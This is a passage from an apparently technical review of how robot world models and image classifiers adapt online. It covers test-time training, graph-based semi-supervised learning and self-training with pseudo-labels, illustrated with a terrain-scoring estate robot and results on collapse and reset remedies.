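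*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* examined what the updates change. At each replan, the experimenters reset the simulator to the same state and tried nine different actions. This let them split the prediction error for an action $a$ into a part $b$ that all actions share and a part $d(a)$ that depends on the action. A shared error might seem harmless, since it doesn't change how the actions compare with each other. But the planner compares each prediction with the goal $g$, and if $z^{+}(a)$ is the true outcome, then

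$$\lVert z^{+}(a) + b + d(a) - g \rVert = \lVert z^{+}(a) + d(a) - (g - b) \rVert .$$

The planner therefore steers towards $g - b$ instead of $g$. On one unfamiliar shape, AdaJEPA cut the mean squared size of the shared error by 54%, but that of the action-dependent error by only 7%. In a variant that adapts only the predictor, adding just the shared correction to the frozen model recovered 91% of the planning gain. Most of the benefit came from shifting the planner's target, and the model learned little about how actions differ in their effects.

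### A fresh start every episode

AdaJEPA restores the pretrained model for every episode, and an episode has at most 20 replans by default, so the parameters never move more than 20 small steps from their original values. The experiments show that short adaptations from a known starting point work well, but they do not test the months of accumulated change that the estate robot would go through.

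Simply leaving out the restart between episodes can make the model perform worse. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, when a learner similar to AdaJEPA carried its changes through 150 episodes, its success rate on two block shapes fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. Part of the shared error was specific to each episode, so the correction learned in earlier episodes pointed in the wrong direction.

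Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, found the opposite. They kept all updates for 500 episodes and trained on a growing store of past transitions. Prediction error fell by 83% on average, and planning improved under all eight changes they tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.267 for the frozen model, compared with 0.571 for the updated model over the whole run and 0.678 at its best checkpoints.

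The test conditions explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues changed the physics once and then held it fixed, so a correction from one episode remained valid in the next. They did not test a second change or a return to the original physics, or measure forgetting. Their episodes lasted 50 to 300 simulation steps, so 500 episodes total 25,000 to 150,000 steps. The estate robot's camera takes ten images a second, so it would take 42 minutes to about four hours to capture that many images.

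One compromise is to use two learners. The system in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* has a fast learner that restarts each episode and a slow one that keeps a small update from each episode. With one of the two planners tested, it succeeded in 78.1% of block-pushing episodes, compared with 65.0% for AdaJEPA.

### Changing the weights or adding a correction

Instead of changing the pretrained weights, one can freeze them and train a small correction beside them. Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich-Residuals*, place corrections before and after the predictor. In simplified form,

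$$h = f\bigl(z_t + r_{\text{in}}(z_t),\ u_t + r_{\text{act}}(u_t, p_t)\bigr), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = h + r_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $p_t$ encodes the machine's own position and motion. The corrections $r$ start at or near zero, so the system initially behaves like the frozen model. They have about 99,500 parameters in total, whereas AdaJEPA changes between 3.7 and 9.9 million. The training signal is still the prediction error, and the corrections also restart every episode.

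Soni and colleagues compared this with two versions of AdaJEPA, which change the end of the encoder and either the last or the first block of the predictor. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of their 21 simulated conditions.

| Condition | Frozen | AdaJEPA, last block | AdaJEPA, first block | Added corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, damping × 50 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 66.0 |
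| Unfamiliar mazes | 45.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Unfamiliar square block | 22.4 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 39.2 |
| Blurred images | 50.4 | 69.2 | 82.8 | 72.8 |
| Red outline | 29.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 42.4 |
| Red block | 14.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| All 21 conditions | 49.2 | 63.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 |

The added corrections did about as well as the better AdaJEPA version when the physics changed, but worse when the images changed. No method helped with the red block. Soni and colleagues attribute the difficulty with appearance to the frozen encoder, since later corrections can't fully recover information the encoder has lost.

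### Tests on real robots

In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) used a real robot arm that pushes a box to test adding corrections to a frozen model. The frozen model alone succeeded in 86.7% of runs under normal conditions, but in none with a hidden weight on one side of the box and in 3.3% with a cloth under half of the track. The team then trained corrections on three attempts in each condition, which came to only 24 camera frames. Success rose to 90% with the weight and 100% with the cloth, over 30 runs each. Retraining the model's existing parameters on the same amount of experience also reached 100% with the cloth, but only 20% with the weight.

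These are large recoveries from very little data, but they are specific to the altered condition. In simulation, the same method reached only 56.7% with the displaced weight. Once the weight was removed, the correction learned with it reduced success on the normal task from 85.3% to 54%. A robot that sometimes carries a toolbox would need a way to select the right correction.

The simulation also showed that prediction error is an unreliable guide to success. Suliga and colleagues trained another correction on the normal box and tested it on the weighted one. It reduced error about 95% as much as the weight-specific correction did in the side camera's view, and about 72% as much in the wrist camera's. But the robot succeeded in 6% of runs with it, compared with 72% with the weight-specific correction.

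In *AdaWorldPolicy* (Yuan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), prediction error changes the robot's actions as well as its predictions. One network proposes actions without searching through predicted outcomes, and two others predict the camera images and contact forces that will follow. The three networks exchange information through shared layers, and the prediction error adjusts a small set of added parameters, less than 0.1% of the total, in all of them.

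On four real tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard and putting eggs in a box, average success under familiar conditions was 72.5% without online learning and 76.3% with it. With 30 trials per task, the difference is four or five successes in 120 trials. When the objects were changed, success at pouring water was 80% without online learning and 90% with it, or 24 and 27 of 30 trials. Differences this small could be due to chance, although Yuan and colleagues report gains on all four tasks under every change they tried.

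The reported rates also don't show how well the final model did by itself, because each rate combines trials during and after learning. For each task and condition, the robot started from the pretrained model, learned during the first 15 trials and ran with fixed parameters for the other 15. Yuan and colleagues add that the predicted images get worse under large changes, such as continuously varying light.

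### What outcome labels leave out

An outcome label describes only the action that the machine took, so the estate robot learns nothing about ground that it steers around. In the block-pushing tests, AdaJEPA barely reduced the action-dependent error, perhaps because each episode gave at most 20 outcomes, with only one action tried in each state. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* points out that a model can fit all of its own outcomes and still be wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. Forecasts of people's behavior have the same limitation, because a car that brakes for a cyclist does not observe what the cyclist would have done if the car had not braked.

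Rare events are missing simply because the robot seldom encounters them. If a gate swings open into the robot's path once in 10,000 passes, a robot that makes 1,000 passes has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. Even when the robot does see a rare event, the label may have little effect. AdaJEPA drops a transition from its buffer after five newer ones arrive, and at the end of the episode it discards whatever the model learned. JEPA-TTT keeps every example but draws its training batches of 64 at random, so a given example among 100,000 would appear about once every 1,600 updates. For the most serious events, such as hitting a person, the label also arrives too late to prevent the harm.

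A model also can't learn from outcomes alone what things are or how much they matter. A tracked path shows where a pedestrian went, but not that the pedestrian was a child. T4P takes each road user's class as an input, but its five classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, motorcycle and unknown) don't separate children from adults. Its individual vectors might capture a child's sudden changes of direction, but they could not show that a car should leave more room.

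People supply the goal for the world models too. AdaJEPA needs an image of the goal. JEPA-TTT scores predicted states with a separate network, which Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled scores and then froze. New outcomes improve the model's predictions but don't change the scoring network, so if that network gives a dangerous state a high score, later updates won't correct it.

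## When can data without labels or outcomes improve a model at all?

Most of the ground in the estate robot's photographs never gets a human label or an outcome label, because the robot doesn't drive on it. The photographs show which kinds of ground are common and which look alike, but not how hard any of them is to cross. They can improve the model only if how the ground looks is related to how hard it is to cross.

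Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) state this condition in terms of probability in *Semi-Supervised Learning*. Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct score. Unlabelled images are samples from $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, but the model has to learn $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of scores for a given image. The unlabelled images can therefore help only if what they reveal about $p(x)$ also gives information about $p(y \mid x)$. Otherwise, they may make the model worse.

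For example, the robots Husky and Spot photograph the same low branches, but the branches stop only Spot. The distribution of photographs, $p(x)$, is therefore the same for both robots, although the correct scores differ. More photographs of branches won't show which score is correct for which robot.

### Smoothness, clusters and manifolds

Chapelle and colleagues describe several assumptions that would provide the link. Under the *smoothness assumption*, two inputs that are close together in a region where data are dense should have similar outputs. For example, two photographs of similar gravel should get similar scores. The assumption also applies through intermediate steps, so if a series of common images leads gradually from one kind of gravel to another, both kinds should get similar scores even if they look quite different.

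The *cluster assumption* is that inputs in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, such as passable or impassable. One class may have several clusters, such as grass and gravel. Equivalently, the boundary between classes runs through a region with few data. Chapelle and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 is a very narrow zero that people seldom write. Terrain often has no such gap. After a wet week, a meadow can contain every stage between firm turf and bog, and the robot may start to sink at a very common stage.

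The *manifold assumption* is that inputs with many dimensions lie close to a surface with far fewer, called a manifold. A picture of gravel has thousands of pixel values, but most of the variation between pictures may come from a few causes, such as light, moisture and viewing angle. A learner can measure distance along the surface. Gravel at noon and gravel at dusk have very different pixel values, but pictures from the hours in between connect them. But a series of pictures can connect firm turf to bog in the same way, because moisture also varies continuously.

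COTRATE already relies on this kind of smoothness assumption when it extends a driven strip's score to similar-looking ground. Chapelle and colleagues cautioned that semi-supervised smoothness was less clearly beneficial for predicting numbers than for predicting classes. That caution applies to many terrain models, which predict a number.

### Spreading labels over a graph

A graph makes these assumptions concrete. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, treat every example, labelled or not, as a node and connect similar examples. The weight $w_{ij}$ of a connection is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Labelled nodes keep their labels, 0 or 1, and the method chooses the other values $f$ to minimise

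$$E(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\bigl(f(i) - f(j)\bigr)^2 .$$

Each term penalises a difference between the outputs for two similar inputs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every unlabelled value is zero, which gives

$$f(j) = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\, f(i)}{\sum_i w_{ij}} .$$

Every unlabelled node therefore has the weighted average of its neighbours' values.

Suppose the estate robot has five photographs that form a chain: mud, churned turf, thin grass, wet grass and dry grass. Each link has a weight of 1. The operator has labelled only the mud, as 0 (impassable), and the dry grass, as 1 (easy). The solution gives churned turf 0.25, thin grass 0.5 and wet grass 0.75. Each of these values is the average of the values on either side of it in the chain.

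Now suppose that wet grass and mud look alike in dim light, so the software adds a false link between them, also with a weight of 1. Wet grass then has three neighbours, and the equations become

$$f_2 = \frac{0 + f_3}{2}, \qquad f_3 = \frac{f_2 + f_4}{2}, \qquad f_4 = \frac{f_3 + 1 + 0}{3},$$

where $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ are the scores of churned turf, thin grass and wet grass. The solution is $1/7$, $2/7$ and $3/7$. The table also shows what happens if the false link instead connects churned turf to dry grass.

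| Graph | Mud (label) | Churned turf | Thin grass | Wet grass | Dry grass (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chain | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| False link, mud to wet grass | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1 |
| False link, churned turf to dry grass | 0 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1 |

If the robot crosses only ground that scores above 0.5, the first false link makes it avoid good wet grass, and the second sends it into churned turf. Each link changes all three unlabelled scores, although it touches only one unlabelled photograph. In Zhu and colleagues' random-walk interpretation, a node's score is the probability that a walk along randomly chosen links reaches a node labelled 1 before one labelled 0. A false link therefore gives walks from the whole neighbourhood a shorter route to the wrong label.

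Zhu and colleagues warn against "fully" trusting the graph, because its weights are often poor estimates and may not reflect the distinction that matters. On real data, a cut-off at 0.5 tended to put far too many examples in one class. They corrected for this using the expected proportion of each class, but on the estate that proportion would change with the seasons.

The method also tunes the weights to make the labels more confident, meaning closer to 0 or 1. But confidence is highest when the similarity measure becomes so strict that labels pass only from each example to its nearest neighbour. All the labels are then certain, whether or not they are right, so the method needs an extra smoothing step to avoid this solution.

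### Learning from a stream

*Online Manifold Regularization* (Goldberg, Li and Zhu, 2008) uses the example of a mobile robot that keeps collecting images and learns to recognise objects with little human feedback. At each step, the learner receives an input, makes a prediction, occasionally gets the true label and then updates its model.

Manifold regularisation adds the graph penalty to ordinary training. It produces a function that can score new images as well as those already in the graph. In the online version, the learner takes one gradient step at each time $t$ to reduce

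$$J_t(f) = \frac{T}{l}\,\delta(y_t)\,c\bigl(f(x_t), y_t\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{it}\bigl(f(x_i) - f(x_t)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction error $c$ on a labelled input. The switch $\delta(y_t)$ is 1 if a label has arrived and 0 otherwise, and $T/l$ is the total number of inputs divided by the number of labelled ones. If one input in a hundred has a label, the error on each labelled input is multiplied by 100. The second term penalises complicated functions, and the third penalises differences between the new output and the outputs for similar earlier inputs. Engineers set the balance with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. An unlabelled input affects the update only through the last two terms.

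In their slides *Online Semi-Supervised Learning*, Goldberg and colleagues explain that this exact version is impractical because it stores all $T$ inputs and compares each new input with every earlier one, so the total computing time grows with $T^2$. The estate robot's 26 million images would require about 340 trillion comparisons.

One approximation keeps a fixed number of recent inputs in a buffer and builds the graph only among those. The other groups inputs into clusters and uses the clusters as nodes. In the reported experiments, the running time of both grew in proportion to the number of inputs. When the data came from a fixed distribution, training with a buffer that favoured labelled examples was as accurate as training on all the data at once.

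One can also fix the number of nodes at $k$ and merge similar ones to make room for new images. The graph then has at most $k^2$ weights, and solving the averaging equations directly takes about $k^3$ operations. With 500 nodes, that is at most 250,000 weights and roughly 125 million operations per update, however long the robot has been running. The risk is that merging could put wet grass and mud in the same node, where they must share a score.

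Goldberg and colleagues' exact method has a *no-regret* guarantee, which means that in the long run its average loss will be no higher than that of the best single function chosen in hindsight. This guarantee is weak in a changing environment. If the right answers keep reversing, no single function does well, so the learner can meet the guarantee and still be very inaccurate. The loss also includes the graph penalty, which penalizes disagreement across false links as much as across true ones.

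### How many labels can unlabelled data save?

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, examined what unlabelled data can achieve when nothing is assumed about how the data relate to the labels. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution $p(x)$, as if it had unlimited unlabelled data, and asked how many labels it would still need in the worst case.

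Their simplest task is to find a threshold on a line. For the estate robot, this could be the wetness above which the wheels sink. Suppose the learner must keep its error below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. Without unlabelled data, $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels are enough. With perfect knowledge of $p(x)$, $(\ln(1/\delta) + \ln 2)/(2\varepsilon)$ are enough. For an error of 1% and a probability of 95%, this is 300 labels without unlabelled data and 185 with perfect knowledge of $p(x)$.

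The labels leave a gap between the wettest patch known to be passable and the driest known to be impassable. A learner that knows $p(x)$ needs fewer labels because it can place the threshold so that half of the ground in the gap falls on each side. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, when the allowed error is small, no method can reduce the number of labels needed by much more than half.

The proof stretches the line where data are dense until the data are evenly spread. A threshold is still a threshold after the stretching, so every smooth distribution poses the same problem as a uniform one. This includes distributions with obvious clusters. Clusters help only if something links them to the labels.

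A strict form of the cluster assumption provides such a link and increases the possible saving. Ben-David and colleagues estimate that the saving is then at most a factor of about $d$, the number of dimensions. This is negligible in one dimension but could be large for image features with hundreds of dimensions.

They conjectured that, without such assumptions, the saving never exceeds a constant factor for any class of functions. Later theory is more mixed. *Unlabeled data: Now it helps, now it doesn't* identifies large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning does significantly better than learning from labels alone, and *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013) presents a result against the belief that the saving is marginal without such assumptions. In 2019, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues wrote in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that researchers still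 did not fully understand when unlabeled data helps.

### When unlabelled data make a model worse

A learner can lose accuracy by following the cluster assumption even when each class forms a single cluster. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with one narrow bell curve and one wide one, in which a threshold placed where the data are sparsest makes about a quarter more errors than the best threshold. In another example, two equally wide bell curves overlap so much that the best boundary lies exactly where the data are densest.

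More data doesn't fix a model that has the wrong form. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman et al., 2003) showed mathematically that unlabelled data can increase a classifier's error even where extra labelled data would reduce it. The cause is bias, the error that comes from the model's assumptions rather than from a shortage of data.

Suppose the passable ground on the estate is pale gravel and dark wet grass, the impassable ground is dark mud, and the engineers model each class as a single bell-shaped cluster. The labels favour a split between passable and impassable ground. But the robot has nearly 9,000 unlabelled images for every labelled one, and two clusters may fit those images best if one is pale and the other dark. The model would then group wet grass with mud, and more unlabelled images would only reinforce that grouping.

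In the field, the unlabelled data may also differ from the labelled data. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, review three such differences, each of which can make semi-supervised learning worse than using the labels alone:

- The unlabelled data contain classes that the labels don't cover. The estate robot's summer labels include no snow, but the graph method would still give snow a score between 0 and 1, because it has no way to mark an input as unknown.
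- The features change. If the robot's camera switches to greyscale at night, the model loses the colour information it used to separate grass from mud.
- The inputs come from a different distribution, such as winter photographs of ground that the operator labelled in summer.

Removing unsuitable data is difficult. Checking them by hand would defeat the purpose of using unlabelled data, and Guo and colleagues note that standard detectors for unfamiliar inputs usually need many labelled examples of familiar ones. Changed features are the exception, since software can recognise a greyscale image without knowing what it shows. Other methods keep suspicious examples but give them less weight, or use them only to learn general visual features. Guo and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the degree of mismatch and reporting the worst case as well as the average. They describe the question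 of when mismatched data help and when they do harm as still open.

### OSNN on streams with few labels

In *OSNN*, Soares and Minku (2021) tested semi-supervised learning on streams whose distributions change. Their network summarises the data with a fixed number of movable points, called centres. Each centre moves towards nearby unlabelled examples and nearby labelled examples of the locally more common class, and away from labelled examples of the less common class. The network then builds a graph from the centres and the most recent examples. It gives each unlabelled example a target equal to the weighted average of its neighbours' values, as in the chain, and trains on these targets alongside the true labels. The computation per update depends on the number of centres, recent examples and input dimensions, but not on the length of the stream.

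The first experiments used two streams of 1,500 examples, each with only ten labels. One stream consisted of images of the digit 1 that lie close to a five-dimensional manifold. On this stream, OSNN's average accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 55.0% for a version that ignored the unlabelled examples. The other stream had misleading clusters and no manifold, and OSNN did worse than the labels-only version (51.3% against 54.7%). Guessing would score about 50%, so neither version learned much, but the unlabelled data helped on the first stream and hurt on the second, as the theory predicts.

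Soares and Minku then tested OSNN and the labels-only version on 72 streams, 60 artificial and 12 real, with labels for 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. The labels-only version did significantly better when the labelled examples were chosen at random, and OSNN did significantly better when the labels came from only some regions of the input space. The estate robot is closer to the second case, because its operator labelled only the ground along one route. However, the artificial streams included new labels after every change, while the estate robot's human labels all date from its first day.

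Overall, OSNN also matched or beat six established stream learners that didn't use the unlabelled data. With randomly chosen labels, it tied with the best three, but the unlabelled data can't explain that result because the same network did better without those data. Soares and Minku mention later work in which Goldberg and colleagues' online method performed worse than methods that had no way to handle drift. A method designed for a changing stream may therefore still handle change poorly.

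### What a few labels add

If the operator swapped the two labels in the chain, every score $f$ would become $1 - f$, but the penalty $E$ would stay the same. Without labels, giving every photograph the same score would reduce $E$ to zero. The graph can group images, but the meaning of each group has to come from a person or an outcome.

A few labels can be enough if they are spread widely. If ground falls into two equally common clusters, each with one correct label, ten labels chosen at random have a 1 in 512 chance of missing a cluster. Chapelle and colleagues cite a more general result for data whose distribution separates into classes in only one way. With unlimited unlabelled data, the error falls exponentially towards its minimum as the number of labels grows. The operator's 3,000 labelled images may still miss whole clusters, because they all come from one dry drive.

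Labels can also reveal that an assumption has failed. Ben-David and colleagues object that one well-known framework for semi-supervised learning offers no way to verify its assumptions. Labels that the model has trained on are a poor test, since Zhu and colleagues' method reproduces them exactly even if the links are wrong. The check needs labels that the model hasn't trained on, and it needs more of them to detect smaller errors.

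Wet grass scored 0.43 in the chain with the false link to mud. If the robot is then sent across wet grass and crosses it easily, the outcome label is 1, which shows the error. Adding that label to the graph raises churned turf to 0.33 and thin grass to 0.67. The false link no longer affects these two scores because both of its ends now have fixed values. A thousand more unlabelled photographs of wet grass could have made the scores worse, since each might have added another false link to mud.

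## What happens when a model learns from its own guesses?

The estate robot's model can train on its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, for images that never get a human label or an outcome label, but some of those guesses are wrong.

Learning from its own guesses often improves a model when the new data resemble the old. In *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, Doak, Smith and Ingram trained a classifier to recognise ships in satellite photographs. When only 5 to 10% of the images had labels, training the classifier on its own predictions for the rest improved its performance by about 10%. Those images all came from one collection, so the result may not hold for a robot whose surroundings change.

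### Three update rules

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ gives image $x$ a probability $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ of belonging to class $c$. *Pseudo-labelling* treats the most probable class as the true one and trains on it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\, p_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

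The model changes because the rule rounds a probability to a definite label. If the model gives a patch a 60% chance of being passable and trains on that same 60% as its target, the gradient is zero. Rounding the target to 100% pushes the output up, whether or not the patch is passable.

*Entropy minimisation* has a similar effect without choosing a label. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes, and it is zero when one class has all of it. For a batch of $B$ images, the update is

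$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \left[ -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid x_i) \log p_\theta(c \mid x_i) \right].$$

With two classes, the model computes a score $z$ and converts it to a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The slope of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, so a step that reduces entropy moves $z$ away from zero and strengthens the model's current guess. A collapsed model that confidently puts every image in the same class has almost zero entropy, so minimizing entropy does nothing to prevent collapse.

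*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compares two common methods of this kind. TENT minimises entropy on every batch by training only the scale and shift parameters in the layers that standardise the network's internal signals. EATA does the same but skips images with uncertain or repetitive predictions, and it penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the original task.

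*Teacher-student* methods keep two copies of the model. The teacher, with parameters $\phi$, labels an image, and the student, with parameters $\theta$, learns to give the same answer for an altered version, for instance one with different colours. After each student update, the teacher moves a little towards the student:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\,\phi + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta .$$

With the common setting $\alpha = 0.999$, the teacher moves only a thousandth of the way to the student at each step, so one bad update has little effect. But the original parameters' share of the teacher shrinks to $\alpha^n$ after $n$ updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. At one update per second, the estate robot would make 5,000 updates in 83 minutes.

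Under all of these rules, the updates depend on the incoming data, so anyone who can influence the unlabelled stream can influence the model.

### Gradual and sudden shifts

Suppose the robot tells mud from gravel by brightness alone. Mud has a brightness value of −1 and gravel +1, and the model labels anything above a threshold of 0 as passable. After each batch, the software resets the threshold to the midpoint between the average values of the two pseudo-labelled groups.

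When the sun comes out, every value rises by 0.5. Mud is now at −0.5 and gravel at 1.5, so the old threshold still labels both correctly. The new threshold is $(-0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5$. If the values rise by another 0.5, the threshold moves to 1. The model can follow such changes for as long as they continue.

Now suppose the values instead rise by 1.2 all at once. Mud is at 0.2 and gravel at 2.2, so the model labels both as passable, leaving the impassable group empty. If the software keeps that group's old average of −1, the passable group's average is 1.2 and the threshold moves only to 0.1. Mud is still labelled passable, and repeating the update changes nothing.

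The model's average confidence does not reveal the problem. Measured as distance from the threshold, it rises from 1 before the jump to 1.2 just after it. The mud patches' closeness to the threshold is a clue, but a jump of 2 would remove it by putting mud at 1 and gravel at 3. Entropy minimisation would make the problem worse by lowering the threshold, since that makes the model more confident about both groups.

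If the same rise of 1.2 comes in three steps of 0.4, the threshold follows it to 1.2 without error. In this example, any single shift smaller than 1 is safe, because each class starts at a distance of 1 from the threshold. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves a more general result, which bounds the error of self-training for regularised linear classifiers when each shift is small compared with the margin around the decision boundary. Adapting directly to the final data can fail completely in the same setting. However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it guarantees little for a robot that makes thousands of updates.

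Whether a change is gradual for the model also depends on when the robot observes it. If snow falls slowly over a weekend while the robot is in its shed, the model receives the whole change at once on Monday morning.

### Collapse on long streams

Most of the long tests use image classifiers and photographs with artificial noise, blur or fog. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 such corruptions to photographs from 1,000 classes. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) ran a simple teacher-student method through the usual ImageNet-C sequence 20 times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. CCC, a benchmark in which each corruption fades gradually into the next, is long enough to need no repetition.

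| Model | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |

The slowly updated teacher seems to work after one pass, and the damage appears only on longer streams. Sójka and colleagues also tested four published methods on five long benchmarks at two batch sizes. Accuracy was at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases with the original moving teachers, and in three of 40 with frozen teachers.

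The CCC results also show that self-training can fail even when conditions change gradually. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on parameter changes. On CCC's hardest level, ETA's accuracy was 0.32%, compared with 1.27% for the unadapted model. Most of the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start, so a slow transition between corruptions could not help.

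Class proportions matter too. A robot may see only grass for an hour, and training on its predictions from that hour can make the model predict grass elsewhere. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) created ImageNet-C streams dominated by a small, changing set of classes. They ran EATA with the penalty switched off and at 60 times the learning rate at which it was stable. They counted a run as collapsed if the model's error rate on clean images afterwards was above 95%, and four of eight runs collapsed. At the stable learning rate, none of three runs on this kind of stream collapsed, so the skewed classes alone were not enough to cause it.

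Amar and Lindenbaum track how much a model's predictions narrow by averaging its class probabilities over a recent window and taking the exponential of the entropy of that average. The result is 1,000 if the model uses 1,000 classes equally and 2 if it uses only two equally. Error tended to rise as this number fell. But the number also falls when the robot really is surrounded by grass, so it does not measure accuracy.

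Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse at all. They used CIFAR-10-C, which has small images from ten classes, and ran TENT and EATA through 256 batches of six severe corruptions without a reset. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, TENT's accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. Their conditions differed from those of the EATA runs that collapsed in almost every respect:

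| Condition | Guha Majumdar and Saha | Amar and Lindenbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Class proportions | No deliberate skew | Strongly skewed and changing |
| Learning rate | One fixed setting | 60 times the stable rate |
| Penalty on parameter changes (EATA) | On | Off |
| Length of stream | 256 batches | Roughly 11,000 batches |
| EATA runs that collapsed | None | 4 of 8 |

Test length alone could account for much of the disagreement. With 64 images per batch, one pass through ImageNet-C takes about 1,170 batches. The teacher-student methods that Sójka and colleagues tested began to deteriorate only after the second or third pass. A test of 256 batches would have covered less than a quarter of the first pass.

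EATA also had little chance to collapse on CIFAR-10-C, because it hardly learned. Its accuracy differed by an average of 0.09 percentage points from that of a method which re-estimates the normalisation statistics for each batch and trains nothing. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filtering of unreliable images, but its filter for repetitive predictions is a more likely cause. That filter skips any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average exceeds 0.05. If the average is spread evenly over ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, and is skipped. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is about 0.03, so the prediction passes.

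TENT kept learning, so its stability over 256 batches is evidence that learning from its own predictions can be stable. But this learning added only about one percentage point of accuracy. Across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, TENT was on average 13.3 points more accurate than the unadapted model, and re-estimating the statistics alone gained 12.2 points. TENT did worse than the unadapted model on six of the 75 combinations, mostly mild changes such as a slight increase in brightness.

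### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to restore the original parameters at fixed intervals. In Lim and colleagues' test on the hardest level of CCC, resetting every 1,000 batches raised ETA's accuracy from 0.32% to 9.77%. However, each reset also erases useful learning. About 40% of the resets reduced accuracy, by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and the model then needed 214 batches on average to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. The average immediate effect was therefore a loss of about two points, but the resets improved accuracy overall because they interrupted the collapse.

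Lim and colleagues instead reset the model when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. They restore the layers nearest the output first, and restore more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. They also pull important parameters back towards values from before the reset. Accuracy rose to 17.10%, and harmful resets lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on average. Some of the resets were unnecessary, because a batch can contain few classes by chance. In one of their tests, though, a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy despite causing more false alarms.

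*Anchoring* continuously keeps the model's parameters close to their original values. One form is EATA's penalty, which raised accuracy on the middle level of CCC from 19.0% to 39.2%. Another is a frozen teacher. The student can still improve on this teacher, because it learns to give consistent answers for altered images and the teacher's normalisation statistics adjust to each new batch, but the student has less freedom to adapt. For CoTTA, an established teacher-student method, freezing the teacher reduced accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%.

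Anchoring also assumes that the original model is still worth staying close to. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that anchoring methods keep pulling at full strength towards an original model whose accuracy is about 1.3% on the hardest level of CCC. It proposes multiplying the pull by $1 - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the original model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. On this level $H$ was about 0.74, so the pull fell to roughly a quarter of its full strength.

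The evidence for this remedy is thin. The full system reduced average error on CCC by 1.05 percentage points compared with the best earlier method, but only about 0.04 points of that came from the parts that the entropy check controls. Most of the rest came from unrelated additions, such as combining the predictions for an image and its mirror image. The check also misses confident errors. If the estate robot's original model confidently classifies snow as gravel, its entropy is low and the anchor pulls at full strength towards the mistake.

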